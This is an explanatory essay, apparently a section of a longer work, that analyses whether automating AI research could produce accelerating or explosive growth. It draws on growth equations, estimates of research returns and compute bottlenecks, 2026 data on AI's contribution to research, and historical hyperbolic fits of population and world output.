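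The slowdown is larger than 20% because the simple argument assumes gradual automation. Developers would then shorten their training runs as progress sped up, so runs would already be short by the time software progress was ten times as fast as in 2025. The spreadsheet starts at that pace with runs that have not been shortened. Epoch's data show no shortening so far, but developers had little reason to shorten them while progress was slower.

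Some of the spreadsheet's simplifications make the explosion too fast and others make it too slow. It models one system being retrained continuously, which is easier than training each new model from scratch. But it leaves out improvements that take effect without retraining, such as better post-training and more efficient use of a finished model. Davidson thinks large improvements of this kind could allow a very fast explosion. He calls the note rough, and its numbers are best used for comparing cases.

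In a longer article on the same question, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider experiments as well as training, since improving an algorithm often requires costly test runs. They point out that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so AI systems might progressively shorten the training and experiments of their successors. (Experiments also compete for scarce computing power, which is a separate obstacle.)

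Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, and Eth and Davidson don't claim otherwise. Their argument is for a long period of accelerating progress, which a minimum training time of a few days would still allow.

### What happens when cycles stop getting shorter

Ord describes four phases that an explosion might go through if each cycle improves ability by a constant factor.

1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at the familiar pace.
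2. AI takes over more of the work. Cycle times fall and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Cycle times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into the top of an S.

In the example with five fixed weeks, the acceleration is nearly over by about year 4.5, and fast exponential growth follows. If the ceiling were around a million times the starting level, that growth would last little more than a year before slowing.

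The constant factor is an assumption that Ord considers plausible but doesn't derive from evidence. If every cycle instead added only a fixed amount, growth at the floor would be linear.

Good data should show cycle times levelling off towards a fixed floor before they reach it. With five fixed weeks, the second doubling takes 0.53 times as long as the first, the fourth takes 0.59 times as long as the third, and the sixth takes 0.73 times as long as the fifth. The ratio climbs towards 1 as the fixed weeks make up more of each cycle. Someone who measured only the first two doublings and assumed a constant ratio would predict a blow-up at year 4.2. Doubling times would still be falling at that date, so the forecast would look reasonable until shortly before then.

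How low the floor will be is still unknown, because today's durations only show where the descent starts.

### Release dates are a poor substitute

Intervals between releases can be a misleading substitute for cycle times, but companies publish release dates far more often. Here are some of OpenAI's releases. The dates for o1 and o3 come from Epoch AI, and the others from OpenAI's announcements.

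| Model | Release | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 7 months |

The intervals, which seem to show cycles getting longer, depend on which models one counts. For example, the list leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already using before Astra's release. Including it would shorten the last interval without changing how long any model took to build.

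Projects also overlap. If every model takes a year to build and a company starts a new one every three months, it releases a model every three months. But a finished model can help from the beginning only with projects that start after it is ready, and those take another year, so the feedback loop is four times as long as the release interval. Chip projects overlap in the same way. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's second generation is deep in development and its third is taking shape, although the first hasn't yet been deployed.

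Release dates can also make a cycle look longer than it is, because a company can use a model for its own research before customers get it. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers programmed Jalapeño with an internal version of Codex, the company's coding system, before that version was for sale. Some releases add post-training to an existing base model, which is a shorter loop than a full round of training.

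People can also lengthen a cycle on purpose. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement-learning training of its latest models because of safety concerns. Two weeks make little difference to a cycle that takes a year. But if the cycle had shrunk to a fixed five weeks, a two-week pause in every round would reduce annual growth from a factor of about 1,000 to about 150.

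## Do research returns outrun rising difficulty?

A short design cycle helps only if it still yields a worthwhile improvement. If ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argued, each gain takes more work than the last. Machines that do research can supply more work as they improve. Growth accelerates if this supply rises faster than the work each gain requires.

### Jones's equation

Economists weigh the two against each other with an equation that Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

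dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant measuring researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some chase the same ideas and all have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0, a fixed staff improves technology by the same percentage every year, as Solomonoff assumed. With β = 0.5, that staff's percentage rate of improvement falls by 29% each time A doubles.

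If β is positive, sustaining even exponential growth in A requires a growing research staff. When research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is r, the return to research.

Ord describes how recent models turn the equation into a feedback loop. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let AI do all the research. A company with a fixed stock of computing power C can run twice as many AI researchers whenever A doubles, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

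dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the standard growth equation with a feedback exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. A blow-up therefore requires λ > β, or equivalently r > 1.

In this model, the AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would where that brought greater returns.

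### Why the time never quite halves

Each doubling takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the one before, so the time halves only if λ − β equals 1. But λ is at most 1, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find, in which case each doubling in this model takes more than half as long as the last. The 2, 1, ½ series requires that researchers never duplicate work and that ideas never get harder to find.

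| λ | β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Blow-up, in first doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 57% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 89% | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 97% | 29 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 100% | never |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | never |

Three rows have the same r, but their blow-up dates differ by a factor of three. The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply.

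With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth accelerates only mildly. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, take 7.5 times as long as the first doubling, compared with ten times as long under steady exponential growth. The growth rate doubles over that period. If the first doubling took six months, the blow-up would come about seven and a half years from the start.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

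The best-known evidence on rising difficulty comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers behind it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. The paper is also the source of the eighteen-fold rise in effort that Thorstad cites for chips, where research productivity fell by almost 7% a year. It found that research productivity fell for crop yields and medical research too.

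Progress can accelerate even while research productivity falls, a point that *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes with the same evidence. People can do more work in parallel and share methods and results so that others have less to repeat. Progress accelerates if these changes outweigh the extra effort that each improvement needs.

As the correction to Bostrom's model showed, research effort on chips rose only as about A^0.19 while transistor counts doubled every two years. That puts r at 1/0.19, or about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

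For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3 with λ set to 1, so r is only about 0.3. This isn't strong evidence against an explosion, because r depends on how A is measured and so can't be compared with the value for transistors. If engineers recorded the square of the transistor count, each doubling of the count would be recorded as two, and r would double without any change in the technology. The threshold of 1 applies only when A is measured so that doubling A doubles research labour, and doubling the economy's productivity doesn't do that.

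The efficiency of AI software comes closer. If a model needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. But most estimates track the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of copies depends on the computing power needed to run it.

### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared ways of estimating r and applied them to several kinds of software. Their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, at about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision. Each estimate is highly uncertain because records of software progress are short, nobody has a complete count of contributors, and when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, the data determine the ratio λ/β much better than either exponent.

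Eth and Davidson used this kind of evidence for AI software and thought r could well be above 1. Davidson and Houlden's later simulations varied r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that it is above 1 and the loop accelerates.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of r. In steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has been growing about threefold a year. Research effort combines people and computing power. Staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold, so the paper sets the growth of effort at threefold as well. The two rates are then equal, which puts r at the threshold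 of 1.

The precision is accidental. The other estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 2.5-fold a year for the long initial stage of training at frontier scale to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. Assuming the same growth in effort, these would give values of r from 0.8 to 2.1.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, suggest skipping λ and β and estimating the feedback exponent p directly, as the slope of a graph of the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability. They show that even if progress doesn't follow a power law exactly, a rate that always stays at or above kA^p, with p above 1, leads to a blow-up no later than the formula for the pure power law gives. But a slope measured on past data reflects investment as well as feedback. AI companies multiplied their staff and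 chips year after year, which would have sped up improvement even without feedback from AI.

Some direct evidence on effort comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. According to the news site The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, per 1% speed-up. Most of the time went into ideas that failed.

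A 33-fold gain equals about 350 gains of 1%. At an average of 16 hours each, they took roughly 5,600 hours, or about three working years. METR calls the 16-hour figure very uncertain. An average also can't show whether later gains took more hours than earlier ones, which is what β measures.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve one of the latest records. At the human rate, that would pay for about a 4% speed-up, but the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such a system to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the fruit it can reach, and people still have to pick the rest. An AI agent's early gains are therefore a poor guide to its later ones. A taller robot reaches more apples, though, so the main question is how much further each new model can reach.

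### How many researchers can work at once?

In the equation, λ is constant however many researchers there are. AI companies now employ at most thousands of researchers. Ten doublings of efficiency would multiply the number of AI researchers by about a thousand and, with λ constant, the last doubling would speed up research by the same proportion as the first.

Phil Trammell, an economist, disputes this in a report for Epoch AI. Extra researchers help only as far as people or machines can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results. The standard models assume that this remains possible without limit, which he finds implausible. He still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

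The claim of a finite date depends heavily on this assumption. If the speed of research rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, any positive β eventually makes growth slower than exponential, as with both corrections to Bostrom's model. But a constant λ even slightly larger than β always gives a blow-up. We can't tell from data on human research teams which is closer to the truth for a population a thousand or a million times as large. An acceleration that lasts for several doublings requires only that λ stay above β over that range.

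### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and the rest went into experiments and other development. If an experiment takes a week on ten thousand chips, a million extra researchers sharing those chips can design more experiments but can't run more.

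How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of labour to computing power when computing power becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour. When σ is 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. When σ is high, clever thinking can replace most experiments.

The usual formula combines labour L and experimental computing power E into research effort R. If each accounts for half of the cost at the start, and all three begin at 1, it is

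R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If E stays at 1 while labour increases, research effort grows as follows (the case σ = 1 is the limit of the formula, R = √(LE)):

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | no limit |

If effective computing power for experiments stays fixed, any σ below 1 limits the speed of research and so rules out a singularity at a finite date. The limit depends heavily on σ. At 0.5, abundant AI labour only doubles research effort, while at 0.9 the limit is so high that something else would probably stop the acceleration first.

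Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used about a decade of data from four leading AI companies to see how the mix of labour and computing power changed with their relative price. When they counted all research computing, σ was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. When they instead measured computing power by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, σ was about zero, so extra labour would be useless without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call these nearly opposite results inconclusive.

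The choice between the two measures depends on how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If they have to test every idea at full size, they gain much less, because a company that uses better algorithms to build a more capable model typically still uses all the computing power it can.

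Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that bottlenecks probably won't limit progress early on. He noted that frontier models had grown faster than the computing power available for research, so companies could run fewer and fewer full-size experiments, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. He also doubted that estimates of σ from other industries, where inputs changed only modestly, are a good guide to the effects of a very large increase in AI labour.

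His point about full-size experiments is strong evidence against σ near zero. It is weaker evidence for a high σ, because total computing power for research was rising throughout. Labour and chips have grown at similar rates, so there are hardly any past examples of labour growing a great deal while chips stayed the same, as an explosion in software alone would require.

Acceleration can stop even when σ = 1, which sets no ceiling. If labour accounts for half of research effort and computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour raises effort by a factor of only √2. That halves the effective λ, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6. If better algorithms also proportionally reduce the computing power each experiment needs, both inputs double together and r returns to 1.2. When r is near 1, whether progress accelerates therefore depends on whether better algorithms make experiments less demanding in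 this way.

Algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress had been faster at frontier scale than at small scale. In an extreme version of this dependence, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until someone builds a larger cluster, and capability stalls at T². Another explanation for the finding is that researchers looked for large-scale algorithms because they expected to have larger computers. If the number of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of algorithm.

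### When people still do part of the work

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation leads to explosive growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat production and research as collections of tasks that either people or machines perform. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1 and some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit growth, however good machines become at everything else.

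If σ is 1, partial automation can be enough. Suppose research effort rises with the stock of machines K as K^κ, and output is A^η K^α times a fixed contribution from labour. The economy invests a constant share of its output in more machines. Growth then becomes explosive if

(η/(1 − α)) × (κ/β) > 1

The first factor is how many times the stock of machines doubles when technology doubles, since a richer economy invests more. The second is how many times technology doubles when the stock of machines doubles. With η = 1 and α = ⅓, the first factor is 1.5, so κ/β only has to exceed two-thirds. The feedback through investment can therefore make up for research returns that would be too weak on their own.

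Benjamin Jones (2025) later identified three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field of research: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Cunningham and colleagues describe such bottlenecks within AI research, where AI may be able to improve only some of the algorithms a model depends on. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can get only twice as fast. The researchers expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to do the part that is holding it back.

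### Several loops at once

AI can do research on chips as well as on software, and progress in each helps the other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model networks of such research sectors and the feedback through investment. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

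A simplified case with two sectors shows how even 5% can matter. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, on a fixed budget. The amount of AI labour is then proportional to software efficiency multiplied by computing power per dollar, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. In steady growth, each technology grows at its own r times the growth rate of labour. Steady growth therefore requires the two values of r to add up to 1, and growth accelerates if they add up to more.

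If r is 0.8 for software, as in the chess estimate, software alone falls short of the threshold of 1. But if r is 5 for chips, σ is 1 and AI does only 5% of chip research, chips add 5% of 5, or 0.25. The total is then 1.05, just enough for acceleration.

This is the strongest reply to the argument that a low r for software rules out an explosion. But the 5% counts fully only if σ is at least 1, and with strong bottlenecks the other 95% would hold chip research back. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. For that result to hold, people's share of the work would have to keep shrinking. The loop through chips also has to wait for factories, and a minimum cycle time would rule out the singularity itself.

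### How strong the loop was in 2026

Full automation is still an assumption in all of these models. Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the feedback that already exists is strong enough for progress to speed up without any growth in staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to be above 1:

- the return to research, r, which they put at 1;
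- the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. A regression of ECI on training computing power puts the third number at about 6.5, when the second is expressed as the rise in research effort per ECI point. The threshold for the second number is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

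One estimate of how close companies are to the threshold compares two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, evidence that AI made engineers more productive was inconclusive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, but reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain.

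Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from the engineers' own estimates, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same factor. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, that would be 2 to 4% per point.

Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. If research effort still grows threefold a year, the alternatives they list give these thresholds:

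| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold progress, 9% a point would be enough. The conclusion then holds only if the fourfold gain is exaggerated. That seems likely, but it supports the conclusion much less securely than the gap between 9% and 15% does.

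The estimate of research effort is also out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. If such agents made up a tenth of research spending, their growth would have raised total effort 2.6-fold in those six months, compared with 1.7-fold at the usual pace. Unless algorithms improved faster to match, r would be nearer 0.6 and the threshold nearer 27%. Rising use of AI in research can therefore mean that the loop is strong or that companies are spending more to get the same result.

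A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, and the acceleration can be large if a company keeps adding people and chips. At 9% a point, the loop's strength is 0.56, meaning that 1% more algorithmic efficiency leads to 0.56% more research effort. If staff and chips kept growing steadily, efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as it would without the feedback. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, the factor would be 1.4, while a strength of 0.9 would make it 10.

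Anthropic's assessment fits the lower figures. In September 2026 it reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

These numbers are averages over a period when AI was improving quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect the second of their three numbers to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing what to try next is one of the most commonly named human bottlenecks.

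In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two METR researchers who took part in the work, call its calibration very loose and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, from shortages of data to limits on experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, a task where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. Skills that are harder to test, or for which data are scarce, might improve much more slowly. In that case, gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate for years while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy grew at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a system built only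 to improve algorithms might also find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

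## Does the historical record follow a hyperbola?

A blow-up in machine research would be less surprising if human history had already been following a trend towards one. Several researchers have looked for such a trend in long records of population, economic output and major inventions, and some have found hyperbolas that reach infinity this century. The best known reaches it in November 2026.

### A formula for world population

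In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in the journal *Science* for N, the number of people alive in year t:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped those that seemed to copy others. The rest typically lay about 7% from the paper's hyperbola, on which population becomes infinite at 2026.87, the date in the title. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was mostly a joke.

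The formula came from an argument about cooperation. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. People can communicate and work together, so von Foerster and his students supposed that the growth rate of a human population might rise with its size:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

The data gave k = 0.99, which implies a feedback exponent p of 2.01. World population had almost exactly followed the halving series, in which each doubling takes half of the time left before the blow-up.

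They also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have been right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrank as the date got closer, but each is still between about an eighth and a quarter of the time that remained.

The date is also sensitive to the exponent. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, a researcher's blog post, points out that a curve with k = 1.17 and a blow-up around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

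### When and why population left the curve

bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026) reported on the day that the end of the world had not come. The population is about 8.3 billion, according to UN figures in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). The table compares the formula with the record. The figures for 1980 come from a letter to *Science* by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987), as relayed by a German advocacy group in EIKE's *Es ist soweit! Laut Science Magazine* (2026).

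| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.41 billion | 2.1% a year |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | about the same | 2.9% a year |
| mid-2024 | 76 billion | 8.2 billion | 42% a year |
| July 2026 | about 500 billion | 8.3 billion | about 280% a year |

In the formula, population doubles from 2.8 billion in 1960 to about 5.6 billion some 33 years later, which was close to the actual population then. The next doubling, to about 11 billion, was due to take another 17 years but still hasn't happened.

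Writers disagree about when the formula failed. Alexander's *1960* (2019) says that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, and Sandberg puts the departure around 1970. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the formula held until about 1993. Much of the disagreement comes from whether writers look at the growth rate or the size of the population. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, when the formula required only about 1.6%, so population was pulling ahead of the curve. Growth then slowed while the formula's growth rate kept rising, and actual growth fell below the formula's rate some time before 1980. Because population had built up a lead, it took another decade or more to fall back to the curve.

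Population growth slowed mainly because families began to have fewer children, after better medicine, sanitation and food supplies had already lowered death rates. Women had about four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now. The UN expects world population to peak near 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Population couldn't have stayed on the curve much longer. By 2010, the formula required a doubling in about eight years. With 25 years between generations, every woman would have had to raise about 16 children, and the next doubling would have required well over 100 children each. A human generation is a cycle with a minimum length, so Ord's theorem rules out a blow-up. Sandberg mentions Sergei Kapitza's version of the model, which includes this limit. It has no singularity, and its population growth starts to slow around 2000.

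But growth slowed long before it reached the biological limit. The formula failed because people wanted smaller families, a change no one could have predicted from two thousand years of population totals.

Von Foerster might not have minded the slowdown in population growth, since his article ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control on the birth rate that would bring families down to slightly more than two children. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, about the cut he asked for. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern sets the article in the context of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly said how seriously he meant the forecast.

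Some theorists think the feedback loop survived the fall in births. Francis Heylighen, whose argument Sandberg summarises, suggests that people moved from having many children to investing more in each one, which would make technology the more important part of the loop. If he is right, hyperbolic growth should have continued in output or technology after it ended in population.

### More people, more ideas

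Von Foerster's equation doesn't explain why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993, and Sandberg sets out the equations. Let L be the population and A the level of technology. Output is

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − α)

where α is between 0 and 1. Land is limited, so doubling the number of workers less than doubles output. Kremer then makes two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: whenever there is more food than people need to survive, the population grows until the surplus is gone. Output per person therefore stays at subsistence level. If Y/L is constant, then A^(1 − α) must rise in proportion to L^α, so

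L is proportional to A^((1 − α)/α)

If α is one-third, for example, doubling the level of technology allows four times as many people to live. His second assumption is that each person has the same chance of coming up with an improvement, and that improvements build on existing technology:

dA/dt = BLA

The growth rate of technology is therefore BL. The growth rate of population is (1 − α)/α times that, which gives

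dL/dt = B((1 − α)/α)L²

The exponent is 2 again, this time from a theory about food and ideas instead of a fitted curve.

Kremer tested the prediction that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Using estimates that go back a million years, he found that the prediction held for most of history. He also compared societies that had been cut off from each other, and found that those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single curve, and it supports the idea that having more people helps to produce inventions.

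In his equation for technology, ideas never get harder to find. With the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the modern US economy, the model would blow up only if each doubling of technology allowed the population to grow more than eightfold. The Malthusian assumption also no longer holds, because people in richer countries now tend to have fewer children.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

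In 2020, David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbola to the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought output was a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people who each live on $400 a year, a total of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. (The figures are in inflation-adjusted 1990 dollars.)

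The growth rate in his model is proportional to output raised to a power that he estimated at about 0.55. This makes the feedback exponent p about 1.55, so each doubling takes roughly 68% as long as the one before.

He added random shocks, since plagues, wars and lucky inventions change how fast an economy grows afterwards. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of the twenty he plotted, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. But starting from 10,000 BCE, the chance that output would never explode was one in 100 million, and the median explosion date was 1527. Starting from output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

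That range covers only the uncertainty within the model. Roodman also tested whether the model itself was right. For each date in the later part of the series, he fitted the model to earlier data only, simulated what should come next, and found the actual figure's percentile among the simulations. If the model were correct, the 14 results would be spread evenly from the lowest percentiles to the highest. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile, which would happen for any given three dates with a probability of about one in a thousand if the model were correct. The four results since 1990 were all low.

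Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the hyperbola can easily explain, and recent growth has been slower. Output in 2019 was still close to the curve that blows up in 2047, but that curve requires growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. If growth accelerated from that rate with the same exponent, the blow-up would come about 50 years after 2019 instead of 28. Similarly, population in 1980 was still close to its hyperbola, but its growth rate had already fallen below what the curve required.

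Alexander thinks that the acceleration of the world economy ended around 1960, and he attributes this to population. In his account, more food used to mean more people, and therefore more inventors. In the twentieth century, people increasingly spent extra wealth on other things, such as tractors, which do the work of many farmers but "can't invent things". He calls his essay very speculative and credits most of its ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

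Roodman thinks standard economics makes the infinity hard to dismiss, although he doesn't treat it as a forecast. In Robert Solow's 1950s growth model, technology improves at a steady rate that nothing in the economy affects. If investment can improve technology as well as add workers, factories and skills, growth usually becomes explosive. In Roodman's example, technology and the other inputs both start at 1, and output is their product. In each generation, both grow by the previous generation's output, so they go from 1 to 2 to 6 while output goes from 1 to 4 to 36.

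This is the same sequence that Ord's squaring rule gives with a fixed cycle, so it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman also noted that real innovations take time to spread, and that such delays prevent infinities but still allow "really big numbers".

When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. He concluded that long-run growth is unstable and that a future explosion would most plausibly come from AI.

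### One curve or several eras?

The economist Robin Hanson found that estimates of world output over the last two million years fit a sequence of three exponential eras, with fairly quick transitions between them. Sandberg reports that a hyperbola fitted worse.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
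| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The doubling time for industry comes from the fitted curve, but the actual world economy took three times that long to double between 2000 and 2019.

The growth rate stays steady within each era, and the average over history rises because new ways of living replace old ones. On this view, today's growth could stay steady indefinitely, or a fourth era could begin. If the next speed-up were about as large as the last two, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson suggested that the change might come this century if each era lasts about the same number of doublings.

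A sequence of exponential eras can also end in a singularity. If every era had the same number of doublings and each was 144 times faster than the last, all future eras together would take less than 1% as long as the present one. Roodman made this point in reply to people who thought separate eras avoid the infinity. But the argument assumes that a pattern seen in only two transitions would continue forever.

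Ben Garfinkel, a researcher then at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the evidence for a hyperbola is weak. He tested the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century, and rejected it. He also pointed to archaeological research, which uses radiocarbon dates to track population, suggesting that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. That pattern looks more like the start of a new era than a smooth worldwide acceleration. He thought growth within each era might have followed no simple curve and merely stayed below some rough maximum.

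Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up much before the Industrial Revolution. The early figures are certainly unreliable. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many of these studies use, admit that their treatment of early periods is hypothetical. Before 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so an estimate of world output is largely an estimate of population multiplied by a constant. Fits to output therefore mostly rely on the same uncertain numbers as fits to population.

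Roodman replied that Garfinkel had rejected too narrow a claim, that the growth rate is exactly proportional to output (p = 2). Any p above 1 makes output infinite at a finite date, and Roodman's own estimate was 1.55. He also argued that judging which curve fits best requires stating how large the errors should be and whether one error makes the next more likely. A curve that stays too low for a century has correlated errors, which is a different fault from missing at random.

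He is right about the mathematics, but the date is far off if p is close to 1. At the growth rate of 2000 to 2019, the blow-up is about 270 years away if p = 1.1 and 27 years away if p = 2. Roodman also accepted much of the criticism. He said that growth may well accelerate in episodes, that all of them could be in the past, and that sophisticated statistics may not be worthwhile with data this bad.

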